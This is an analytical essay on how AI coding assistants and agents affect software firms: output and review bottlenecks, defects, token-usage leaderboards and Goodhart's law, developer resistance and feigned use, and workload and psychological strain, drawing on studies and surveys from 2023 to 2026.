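Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code that developers changed. The model predicts that this would raise releases by about 9%, close to the measured 10%, so autocomplete may already have produced nearly all the extra releases that writing code faster can produce on its own. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, which is possible in the model only if they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests.

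The model's close fit to the five results is not strong evidence for it, because the researchers chose two numbers to match those results. They call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the real production process. The model also holds human effort fixed at every step, whereas a firm can move engineers from writing code to checking it.

### What happened inside firms

Chen and Stratton can observe such changes because they have data on firms' private code and staff. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events, including commits, issues and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

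They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that have adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that have not yet done so. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed similar paths without AI. This is plausible when legal and security checks delay some firms, but less so if firms buy early because they expect to grow. In an earlier analysis of assistants, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor.

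After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Assistants had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, of which only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. These gains are well below those on GitHub, partly because a firm's average includes engineers who hardly use the tools.

The number of resolved issues and epics did not rise significantly with either type of tool. For agents, the data ruled out a rise in output of more than 12%. Engineers might have taken on larger issues, which a count would miss, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take. The average predicted time did not change.

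The 12% limit may already be out of date. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November version of the paper with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Agents now raise lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the last result is only borderline statistically significant. That central estimate is above the August version's 12% limit. Better agents may explain the increase, but the set of firms has changed too. Finished work has still grown less than half as much as the number of pull requests.

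In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment at firms. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff or 13.8% in engineers.

These limits don't rule out substantial displacement. A firm that needed 12% fewer engineers, as in the earlier example with 100 engineers, would be within the range. The tighter limit on all staff doesn't rule out much more, because engineers can be a small part of the workforce. Technical workers make up about a tenth of employees in Raymond and Dillon's sample, so a typical firm there could lose a quarter of them while its total employment fell by only 2.5%.

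### Why code waits for review

If engineers write code faster but their firms finish only a little more software and employ about as many people, the saved time must be going elsewhere, and much of it seems to go into code review. According to Pipeline Mag's account of the August version, after firms adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

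Suppose a firm opened 100 pull requests a month before adopting agents, and 87 of them needed no changes. It now opens 123, of which about 92 need no changes. The total has risen 23%, but the number that need no changes has risen only about 6%, which is much closer to the small rise in finished work.

The average pull request did not get bigger, so longer submissions don't explain the extra corrections. Agents may be producing worse drafts, or reviewers may have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about working at a company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. The only senior engineer who could approve changes on the project reviewed the junior's work about once a week, so changes would have had to wait even if the code were perfect.

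Firms have responded by moving effort into review. In the November version, according to Woodruff, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the combined total stayed the same, review grew from about a third of the two to about half. Pull requests still waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start.

Hiring more reviewers speeds up review only gradually. About 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Woodruff argues that the number of people who understand each part of a system therefore limits how much a firm can review.

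The queue may also contain more work that nobody would have started before. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, says product managers used to filter ideas because engineering time was expensive, and reviewers have to do more of that filtering now that code is easier to produce. The article also describes a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit benefits from that answer, but the result agrees with the Jellyfish data.

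Some developers don't face this bottleneck. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* contrasts someone building a side project for a dozen users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system. The side-project developer can release code without asking anyone. GitHub has many such developers, which might be one reason releases rose there while the firms in the August data did not finish significantly more work.

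### Defects and outages

Counts of finished work can hide improvements or declines in quality. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the saved time for more testing or for fixing old problems, which customers might not notice as new features. It also suggests that cautious firms use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, and that the benefits may take longer to appear. These explanations are plausible, but Jellyfish sells its software to firms seeking a return on AI, so it has an interest in showing that the benefits exist.

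The firm data show no sign that quality has got much worse. According to Woodruff, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had argued that teams were approving AI-written code without reading it properly and that more of it was breaking, but after reading the paper withdrew both claims as descriptions of the typical firm. If reviewers are catching the additional faults, some of the extra review time is needed to keep software reliable.

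But a count of bug reports gives a misplaced button the same weight as a failed payment system, and the paper has no data on outages. Companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may also be more careful than most.

Other sources are more pessimistic. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* cites data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers. With high AI adoption, teams merged 31% more pull requests without human review, and code churn, which measures how much code teams rewrite or delete, rose by 861%.

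The same article cites figures from CircleCI, which makes tools for testing and releasing software. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's throughput on the main code fell by 7%. A few teams speeding up enormously could raise the average even if most teams didn't speed up, so the figures don't prove that the extra code never gets finished. None of these company figures separates the effect of AI as carefully as the Jellyfish study does, so I would give them much less weight. But they make it likely that some teams have become less careful about checking code.

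Amazon apparently decided that its checks were too weak. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, quotes a Financial Times report that a senior vice-president admitted the availability of Amazon's site had been poor. He or she told junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes. The report linked some incidents to AI, but we can't tell whether AI-written code failed more often than handwritten code without knowing how many changes of each kind Amazon made.

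### Whether AI can do the reviewing

The obvious remedy is to have AI check the code as well. Nearly 80% of the firms in the August data had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but most used it very little. Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. That the bottleneck persisted at these firms is therefore weak evidence that AI review doesn't work.

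The evidence that faster coding does produce more finished software is no better. Ng reports in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* that developers at Jellyfish who used AI review completed about twice as many pull requests, with 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs. But their pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of non-users. If both comparisons involve the same people, the users completed only about 36% as much code (2 × 0.18). Small changes are easier to check and may be just as useful, but the doubling in pull requests doesn't show that users finished twice as much work.

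AI review also catches fewer errors if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. An agent that misunderstood whether former employees could download their payslips might approve code containing that mistake. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood such code as well as human-written code.

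Agents could also make reviewers' work easier by writing better drafts. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on its early users' commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But review doesn't seem to have become easier since then. In the November version of the firm study, which includes five more months of data from 2026, the increase in comments per pull request is 39%, compared with 35% in the August version.

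Firms can ease the bottleneck without fully automating review. Demirer told Eastwood that firms could work in smaller teams, move people to the later stages of development and use AI to reduce approval paperwork. In the illustrative formula above, a 20% increase in human capacity doubled the gain from AI, so even limited help for reviewers could make a large difference.

Chen and Stratton simulated how the pace of review affects software output. According to Woodruff, output in their model rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Over five years, those increases amount to growth of about 10% and 35% a year. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but a gap that large gives managers a strong reason to speed up review.

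Firms could speed up code review with better tests and smaller changes, or by approving more code automatically. Woodruff points out that either approach would shorten approval times, so a firm would also have to track failures after release to know whether its reviews had become faster or just less thorough.

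## How firms push adoption and how workers respond

Giving engineers a licence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. The developers in each pair had the same manager, job and main programming language, and free access to Copilot, but one used it much more. Over two months in spring 2025, the heavier users used Copilot on a median of 33 days and the lighter users on 5.5. The researchers chose pairs with large gaps, so the usual difference between colleagues is probably smaller. Still, many managers have decided that access alone isn't enough.

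### From free licences to dismissal

The mildest approach is to offer tools and training and let engineers decide. Google did not require its engineers to use AI in 2025, although it expected them to work as efficiently as possible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*. The language-learning company Duolingo told its engineers to spend 10% of their time learning about AI tools, but also said it would expect more output from them.

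A company-wide target puts a little more pressure on individuals. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. No individual fails if a company misses such a target, and Amazon told staff that their token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *That doesn’t sound very healthy* that several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching the counts anyway.

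In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, told teams that they would have to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone for it. Because teams have to justify new hires, the rule could reduce hiring even if the tools save little time. Duolingo announced a similar rule that month. After a public backlash, its chief executive said the company was still hiring as fast as before.

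Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, and then changed its review system to offer top performers bonuses of 200% or more (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). "Impact" suggests that Meta wants results, but managers can more easily see how much someone uses AI than what they achieve with it.

In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who did not start using AI coding tools by a deadline.

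Managers have a reasonable argument for some pressure. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. About 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI output, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an article from Google's software research programme DORA. Some of them might find the tools useful if something made them try, but it is hard to choose what to reward.

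### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early 2026, several large technology companies counted the tokens each employee used and let colleagues compare the results. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

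Gergely estimates in *The Pulse* that these tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though Meta probably paid much less. Meta engineers told him that many colleagues ran agents that achieved little or nothing, and one engineer linked some outages to code carelessly generated with AI.

Microsoft had a similar board from January. Its top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that had previously written little code. A fairly new engineer told Gergely about trying not to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes only to throw them away, and gave it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand.

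At Salesforce, a program on engineers' computers showed the minimum they were expected to spend on two AI tools, $170 in total. Engineers could also look up what colleagues spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone on a team spends 10% more than the previous month's average, the team's spending more than triples in a year, even if no one finds a new use for AI.

Amazon staff used the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard, KiroRank. Amazon later retired the leaderboard and told staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, according to LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026). A Microsoft executive sent staff a similar message and warned that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions on use. Uber's technology chief said that encouraging people to use as many tokens as possible had raised costs without necessarily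 making developers more productive.

The reason Meta's leaderboard closed is less clear. It went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. According to a notice, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee who built it had taken it down without being asked, while LeadDev says Meta closed it over concerns that it rewarded consumption instead of useful work. Given the timing, bad publicity seems the most likely trigger. One Meta engineer suspected the leaderboard was really meant to generate data for training AI models, but that fits poorly with an employee having built it independently.

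### Why a measure fails when it becomes a target

Token counts illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose one engineer uses 50 million tokens a month and another uses 10 million, because the first has found more tasks that an agent does well. A manager can learn something useful from the counts if the engineers don't know about them. Once the manager rewards high counts, the second engineer can catch up by leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless project, without learning to use the tool well. An engineer who finds a way to get the same result with fewer tokens also drops down the ranking.

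How much waste a target causes depends on its design. An engineer can meet a weekly-use target with one question a week and gains nothing by asking more, so the waste is small. But once nearly everyone meets the target, firms can learn little from it about who benefits. A ranking always rewards more use, because somebody else can overtake you. Ankit Jain, a company founder quoted by LeadDev, thinks it was a mistake to judge performance by a measure meant to get people started.

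Shopify kept its board tracking token use but renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The company can cut off access when someone's spending jumps, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building. Those questions should make pointless use embarrassing, but the evidence that this approach works comes from the executive who runs it.

Many organisations still measure the impact of AI by counting tokens. In a 2026 LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation did this, but only 19% called the practice effective and 57% called it ineffective.

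A target based on work that colleagues have accepted should be harder to fake. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows a business-software company that set such a target in June 2025, when its technology chief asked engineers to each double their merged pull requests within 12 months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The researchers checked whether engineers had gamed the target. Engineers could have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also rose little when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and further as that person used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each user's output by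 46%. Some of the remaining increase may also have come from AI, for example through better models that everyone began using at once.

These are fairly good reasons to think the extra pull requests contained real work, but they don't show how valuable it was. Human review, which had made the count hard to fake, also became weaker. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure wouldn't detect code that works today and is hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so each pull request became much more expensive.

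This case also does not show that the target caused the gains. Many engineers started using Claude Code after the company announced the target, so the target may have led them to try the tool. But the company also paid for unlimited use, and it gave everyone the target on the same day, so there was no group without a target to compare them with.

### What workers admit to

*Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a survey by Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, found that 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z employees (born from about 1997), admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. These are the most widely reported figures on resistance. Writer sells AI to companies and promotes its own product as a solution in its article on the results.

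The figure doesn't describe programmers. Writer surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the US, UK, France, Germany and Australia, and describes the employees as "non-technical" people who already used AI at work. Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) lists human resources, finance, legal, marketing and sales among the departments in the sample, but not engineering.

"Sabotage" also covers very different behaviour. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that it includes refusing to use AI, tampering with performance reviews and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also using unapproved AI tools and putting company secrets into public ones. Someone who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account to finish sooner may be careless, but isn't resisting AI. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how many of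 the 29% were trying to make AI fail.

The results also don't show resistance growing. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* put the Gen Z figure at 41% in 2025. The rise of three percentage points since then could easily be chance, because Gen Z made up a fifth of the 2026 sample, or at most 480 employees. IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI* put the share among employees of all ages at about a third in the earlier survey, so it may have fallen slightly.

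For programmers, the better evidence concerns feigned use. The technology consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and published the results in autumn 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these answers:

| Statement | Developers who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| AI use is becoming a formal performance measure | 58% |
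| I use AI more often than necessary to meet my organisation's expectations | 52% |
| My organisation judges me on how much I use AI rather than on the quality of my work | 47% |
| I worry I could lose my job if I don't use AI | 37% |

Sugue's article opens by saying that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. The 52% figure doesn't support a claim that strong, because a developer who uses AI for nine useful tasks and one pointless one uses it more than necessary, but not mainly for show.

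Adaptavist advises companies on how their software teams work, so it benefits if managers conclude that their current approach is failing. It told companies to measure results instead of adoption. Writer benefits in a different way, because its figures suggest that companies need a better AI platform. But Adaptavist's results fit what engineers at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon have described, so at least a substantial minority of developers probably use AI for show sometimes.

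Developers can do this and still find the tools useful. In June, Adaptavist surveyed 240 developers in the US and UK about "vibe coding", in which the developer describes the software and AI writes most of it. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI vibe coding boosts output but strains oversight*, reports that 87% said they saved time and 71% said it made them better at their job. In the autumn survey, 41% said they would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't show that opinion changed over the summer.

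### Fear of job loss or doubt about the tools

Better tools should persuade engineers who resist AI because they doubt it works, but probably not those who resist because they fear for their jobs, so it matters which reason is more common.

In the few studies that ask programmers directly, those who don't use AI tools mostly cite doubts about the tools and a lack of time. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 38 people why they didn't use generative AI in their software work. About 23% said they lacked the skills or time, 21% had no need for it, and 19% thought it wasn't good enough or didn't trust its output. Another 13% mentioned security. Fear of losing their job wasn't among the reasons listed. The top three reasons differ by only one or two answers, so their order means little.

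*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises larger surveys with similar findings. In one, 410 developers named code that didn't meet their requirements and trouble controlling the tool as important barriers. Doubt often limits what people use AI for but doesn't stop them from using it altogether. CIO Dive reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, more developers distrusted AI tools than trusted them, and developers were most reluctant to use the tools for high-responsibility tasks such as deployment and monitoring.

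Fear of losing work to AI seems at least as likely to make programmers use it as to make them avoid it. In Miller and colleagues' interviews, both heavier and lighter users thought AI could change or threaten their careers. The lighter users tended to worry that it would make some roles obsolete, while many of the heavier users worried about falling behind other developers and practised more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research in which frequent users trusted AI programming tools more but felt a greater threat to their job security. In a survey of 7,258 web developers, nearly half feared that AI would displace them, yet 63% used it to generate more than half of their code, according to CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement*.

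Fear of job loss appears to matter more among the office workers in Writer's survey, though other reasons were nearly as common. Of those who admitted sabotage, 30% said they feared AI would take their job, which is about 9% of all the employees surveyed (0.29 × 0.30). In the same group, 28% cited security concerns, 26% felt that AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% complained about poor company strategy.

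People may not want to tell a researcher they are afraid, so these answers could understate fear. Researchers also can't tell from them whether an engineer uses AI every day but hides how much time it saves, as we would expect from workers with an incentive to withhold gains. Conaway mentions reports of developers keeping their best prompts and methods from colleagues, though the reported motive was to do better on leaderboards. On present evidence, doubt and lack of time explain non-use among programmers better than fear does, but fear may explain some of the feigned use and secrecy.

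### Which rollout methods work

DORA's *Helping developers adopt generative AI* (Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey) tries to estimate which company practices go with greater use of AI. About 1,000 developers and people in related jobs estimated how much of their team's work AI had supported over three months. The researchers compared teams at companies that had fully adopted a practice with teams at companies that hadn't adopted it at all, adjusting for company size, industry, experience with AI and the other practices.

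| Company practice | Estimated increase in team's use of AI |
| --- | --- |
| A policy on acceptable uses of AI | 451% |
| Time during work hours to learn the tools | 131% |
| Steps to ease developers' worries about AI | 125% |
| Active encouragement to use AI | 27% |
| Openness about the company's AI plans | 11% |
| Compulsory training | Small |

The largest figure, a 451% increase, can't apply to most teams today. It means 5.5 times as much use, which is possible only for a team that started by using AI for 18% of its work or less, because use can't exceed 100%. Causation may also run the other way, since companies whose staff already use AI a lot have more reason to write a policy. The table is therefore weak evidence about the size of any effect. Its most useful result is that learning time had a much stronger association with use than encouragement or compulsory training did.

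Many of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed described something like what the researchers call the "productivity pressure paradox", in which pressure to produce more with a tool leaves too little time to learn it. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours of practice with an agent before it saves two hours a week. Ten weeks of savings would make up for the practice. But if the manager immediately adds two hours of work a week because the tool is supposed to save that much, the engineer may never find the time to practise. One developer said that deadlines left less freedom to explore, so after a few discouraging attempts it was easier to go back to the old way of working.

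Developers also wanted examples from their own work. One found it overwhelming to receive more than ten invitations to AI training in some weeks. But both members of one pair remembered a colleague showing their team how to make an agent build a type of screen component they often needed, so they learned which task to hand over and how. Good examples don't persuade everyone. One developer found a co-worker's recommendations very motivating, while a teammate still rarely used the tool.

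At the company with the pull-request target, gains also seemed to depend more on how much developers used AI than on how long they had used it. The average gain was about the same six months after a developer started using AI as after three. The quarter of developers who used AI most produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. But the most productive people may use AI more, so giving a light user more tokens wouldn't necessarily triple their output. The gain was also small and statistically uncertain in code dating from before 2022. Engineers who maintain old systems may have good reasons to use AI less, which a single target for everyone wouldn't account for.

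There is little direct evidence on the effects of letting engineers choose their tools. In Miller and colleagues' study, Copilot was the only tool approved or measured, so a developer who preferred Cursor could have looked like someone who avoided AI. Writer's definition of sabotage has a similar problem. Some apparent resistance may therefore come from people who want a different tool, and firms could test this cheaply by approving more tools.

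The evidence on job guarantees is weaker still, because none of these studies tested a promise of no layoffs. DORA's 125% estimate covers any steps to ease developers' worries, which could include just explaining the company's plans clearly. Many programmers who fear for their jobs already use AI heavily, so a promise might do little to raise use. It might still encourage engineers to share their methods, but a firm that judged the promise by token counts would miss that gain.

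## Whether the tools lighten or add to the workload

Some engineers say AI has lightened their work, and others say it has made it more intense. Both can be right, because an AI tool can change how long each task takes, how many tasks people do, how many hours they work and how tiring those hours are.

Suppose an engineer does ten tasks a week that take four hours each, including an hour of checking. An agent cuts each task to three hours, but the engineer spends half of that time checking.

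| | Without an agent | With an agent, same tasks | With an agent, more tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per task | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tasks per week | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Hours worked per week | 40 | 30 | 42 |
| Hours spent checking per week | 10 | 15 | 21 |

The week gets longer if the engineer takes on more than a third more tasks. But even with the same number of tasks, the engineer spends more hours checking code, so a 30-hour week could still be more tiring if checking code is harder than writing it.

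### Hours and pace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has some of the best data on working time, from a company that asked its engineers to double their pull requests. It uses the times of commits, pull requests and reviews to estimate when people worked. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of activity far outside a developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. After developers started using AI, the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

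These figures probably overstate the extra hours. Each additional commit leaves a timestamp, so people who produce more in the same hours can appear to work on more days and for longer. Commits made by agents don't seem to explain the pattern, because it was similar when the researchers counted only reviews and newly opened pull requests, which agents didn't author.

Developers' pull requests rose from 1.4 to 2.5 per active day, and the researchers attribute at most a fifth of the gain from AI to working more days. The developers seem to have worked slightly longer and finished many more tasks, but timestamps don't measure how tiring they found the work.

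### Enjoyment before any measurable gain

Engineers can come to like a tool without producing measurably more. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Copilot that Microsoft researchers ran in summer 2023. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at a large software company, and 228 eligible people joined. The researchers randomly assigned engineers new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to avoid generative AI. A third group, who already used Copilot, kept using it. Everyone received a short diary form each day.

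The results on attitudes cover the 106 people who followed their instructions and completed the final survey, including 35 new users and 29 people in the control group. Among new users, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools and their general feelings about work did not change significantly.

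Copilot had no significant effect on how much code people changed, how many pull requests they completed, or how long they spent on development or email. This is only weak evidence that Copilot made no difference, because the groups were small and three weeks is a short time to learn a tool. Participants who were allowed to use AI did so on only 56% of the days they recorded, partly because they often spent the day in meetings or on other non-coding work.

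The changes in attitude are also less certain than you would expect from a randomised trial. The researchers compared each person's answers before and after the trial, but did not report testing whether new users' attitudes changed more than the control group's. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so something other than Copilot probably affected people's answers. Still, the rise in liking was large, and people gave plausible reasons for it. Many said Copilot had taken over repetitive code and made their work less boring.

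In the study, 84% of the themes in written comments were positive. The abstract misleadingly presents this as 84% of participants reporting positive changes in their daily work, although one person could contribute several themes. Of the 88 answers to a question about how the tools had affected feelings about work, 38% reported no change.

### Easier work that is harder to supervise

Developers also enjoy agents, which do much more of the work than the Copilot of 2023. In the survey of 203 agent users in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% said agents reduced their workload, 72% said they reduced the mental effort tasks required, and 72% said they made coding more enjoyable. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observed work sessions and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that developers generally enjoyed agents and thought them suitable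 for straightforward, repetitive work. AI can also help with learning: one developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used it to understand a project quickly instead of spending days on documents, code and handover meetings.

But supervising agents is demanding. In the survey of 203 users, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint, from 59%, was about understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but also rated at least five activities that demanding. About a quarter said they enjoyed coding more with agents but found their work less satisfying. Someone might, for example, enjoy building things faster but take less pride in the result.

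That survey included only current users of agents, so it missed anyone who had tried them and given up. Another survey, of 412 JetBrains employees, is less favourable. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of technical staff who used agents said their cognitive load had fallen, while 31% said it had risen.

### What strain looks like inside a firm

Interviews give a better idea of why some engineers find the work harder. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it introduced AI tools. The company had dropped Copilot after three months because of quality problems and switched to Anthropic's tools. It did not require staff to use AI, but it asked them to rate themselves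 on a five-level scale of AI use and hoped they would reach the upper levels.

The researchers identified five kinds of strain and counted how many people mentioned each at least once:

| Kind of strain | Software engineers (10) | Managers, architects and testers (11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety about answering for AI's work | 10 | 3 |
| Loss of identity as a skilled programmer | 10 | 1 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 2 |
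| More intense mental work | 7 | 1 |
| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 | 6 |

Anxiety about accountability can make a task more stressful even as a tool makes it easier. One senior engineer had to connect a notification feature to two phone systems and didn't know how. He was relieved that Claude could propose a solution, but worried about whether it would work and whether he could stand behind it. Another checked AI-written code line by line because he was accountable for it. He also felt he had to take on more work because he was able to do more.

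Engineers lost satisfaction mainly because AI took over the part of the job they were proud of. One had worked hard at navigating code quickly with keyboard shortcuts, a skill that no longer mattered much. An architect called himself a "prompt monkey", but was also delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" who could build prototypes. All three testers were instead distressed by uncertainty, partly because they struggled to find good uses for AI in their work.

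Staff coped in several ways. Some reviewed the agent's plan before letting it write code, or gave it only routine parts of the work. One engineer began each day by coding without AI to keep his skills, and others tried to solve a problem themselves before asking AI. These habits use up some of the time AI saves. Others decided that their job was to deliver working software, whoever wrote the code. Some found no remedy. Asked how he dealt with the extra mental burden, one lead engineer replied, "I don't. I just keep going."

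The study is much better evidence of what kinds of strain occur than of how common they are. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers asked them directly about their concerns. All but two had worked in software for at least ten years, so they had more invested in the old way of working than recent graduates. The company also makes software for health services and tax authorities, where mistakes can be serious, and this probably increases anxiety about accountability. Still, Alami and colleagues found strain alongside little opposition to AI itself, so managers can't assume that staff who use the tools willingly are coping well.

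### Attempts to measure mental effort

In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues tried to measure strain as people worked. For four days in spring 2025, 21 SAP developers wore wristbands that recorded their pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. The developers also wrote down each task, how long it took, whether they used AI, and how mentally demanding it was on a seven-point scale.

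Developers rated tasks with AI about one point more demanding than tasks without it, after adjustment for task type and length. By the study's estimates, a task would have to last about 2 hours 20 minutes longer to be rated that much more demanding. Yet when asked a general question, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort.

These answers are compatible if developers turned to AI for their hardest tasks. They might rate a difficult bug seven without AI and six with it, but rate the easy tasks they did by hand four. The researchers sorted tasks into only three broad types, so they couldn't rule this out. People may also forget the effort of writing prompts and checking answers when they judge AI as a whole.

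The wristbands took eleven physical measures, but only variation in skin temperature helped to explain the ratings, and it helped very little. Heart rate and skin conductance added nothing detectable.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compared programming with and without AI on two tasks, using ten physical measures. It found differences in two of them, a ratio of brainwaves on the first task and blink rate on the second. Both suggested less mental effort with AI, but neither difference appeared on both tasks. Less effort is not always an improvement, since it may mean the developer is thinking less about code they will have to answer for.

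The physical evidence is too weak to show whether AI makes programming more or less tiring. Surveys and interviews are more informative for now, although they rely on people judging their own effort.

### What decides the outcome

Checking probably matters most, because so much of the reported strain comes from it. At the company with the pull-request target, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

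Reviewers can limit their workload by checking less carefully, but they may worry more as a result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of respondents admitted that they sometimes let agent-written code through without a full grasp of it, since redoing the work would cost too much time. Almost as many, 46%, feared having to answer for code that they couldn't follow or no longer saw as their own. Reviews have also grown longer at firms that adopted agents. Longer reviews might reduce that worry, but they would take up more of the time saved.

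Running several agents at once removes the pauses in a developer's work. If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs six minutes of the developer's attention, a developer with one agent is busy a third of the time. With three agents, the developer gets three times as much done but never has a break, and a fourth agent would only have to wait for the developer's attention. One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* used to do one thing at a time and now works on two or three problems while waiting for AI to respond.

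Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that agents had made them less satisfied with their work. The correlation was modest (0.34), and people who are unhappy at work may find everything more demanding. But many experienced developers limit agents to a few tasks at a time, which suggests that they see a limit to how much they can supervise.

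Raised targets can turn saved time into extra tasks, but this may also happen without them. At the company where all developers had the same pull-request target, weekend and off-hours activity rose more among those who had started using AI than it did in the same month among colleagues who hadn't. Those who started using AI may have been the ones trying hardest to meet the target. But the Danish engineer who felt he had to do more worked at a company that didn't require anyone to use AI, although pressure to reach a higher level of use may have contributed.

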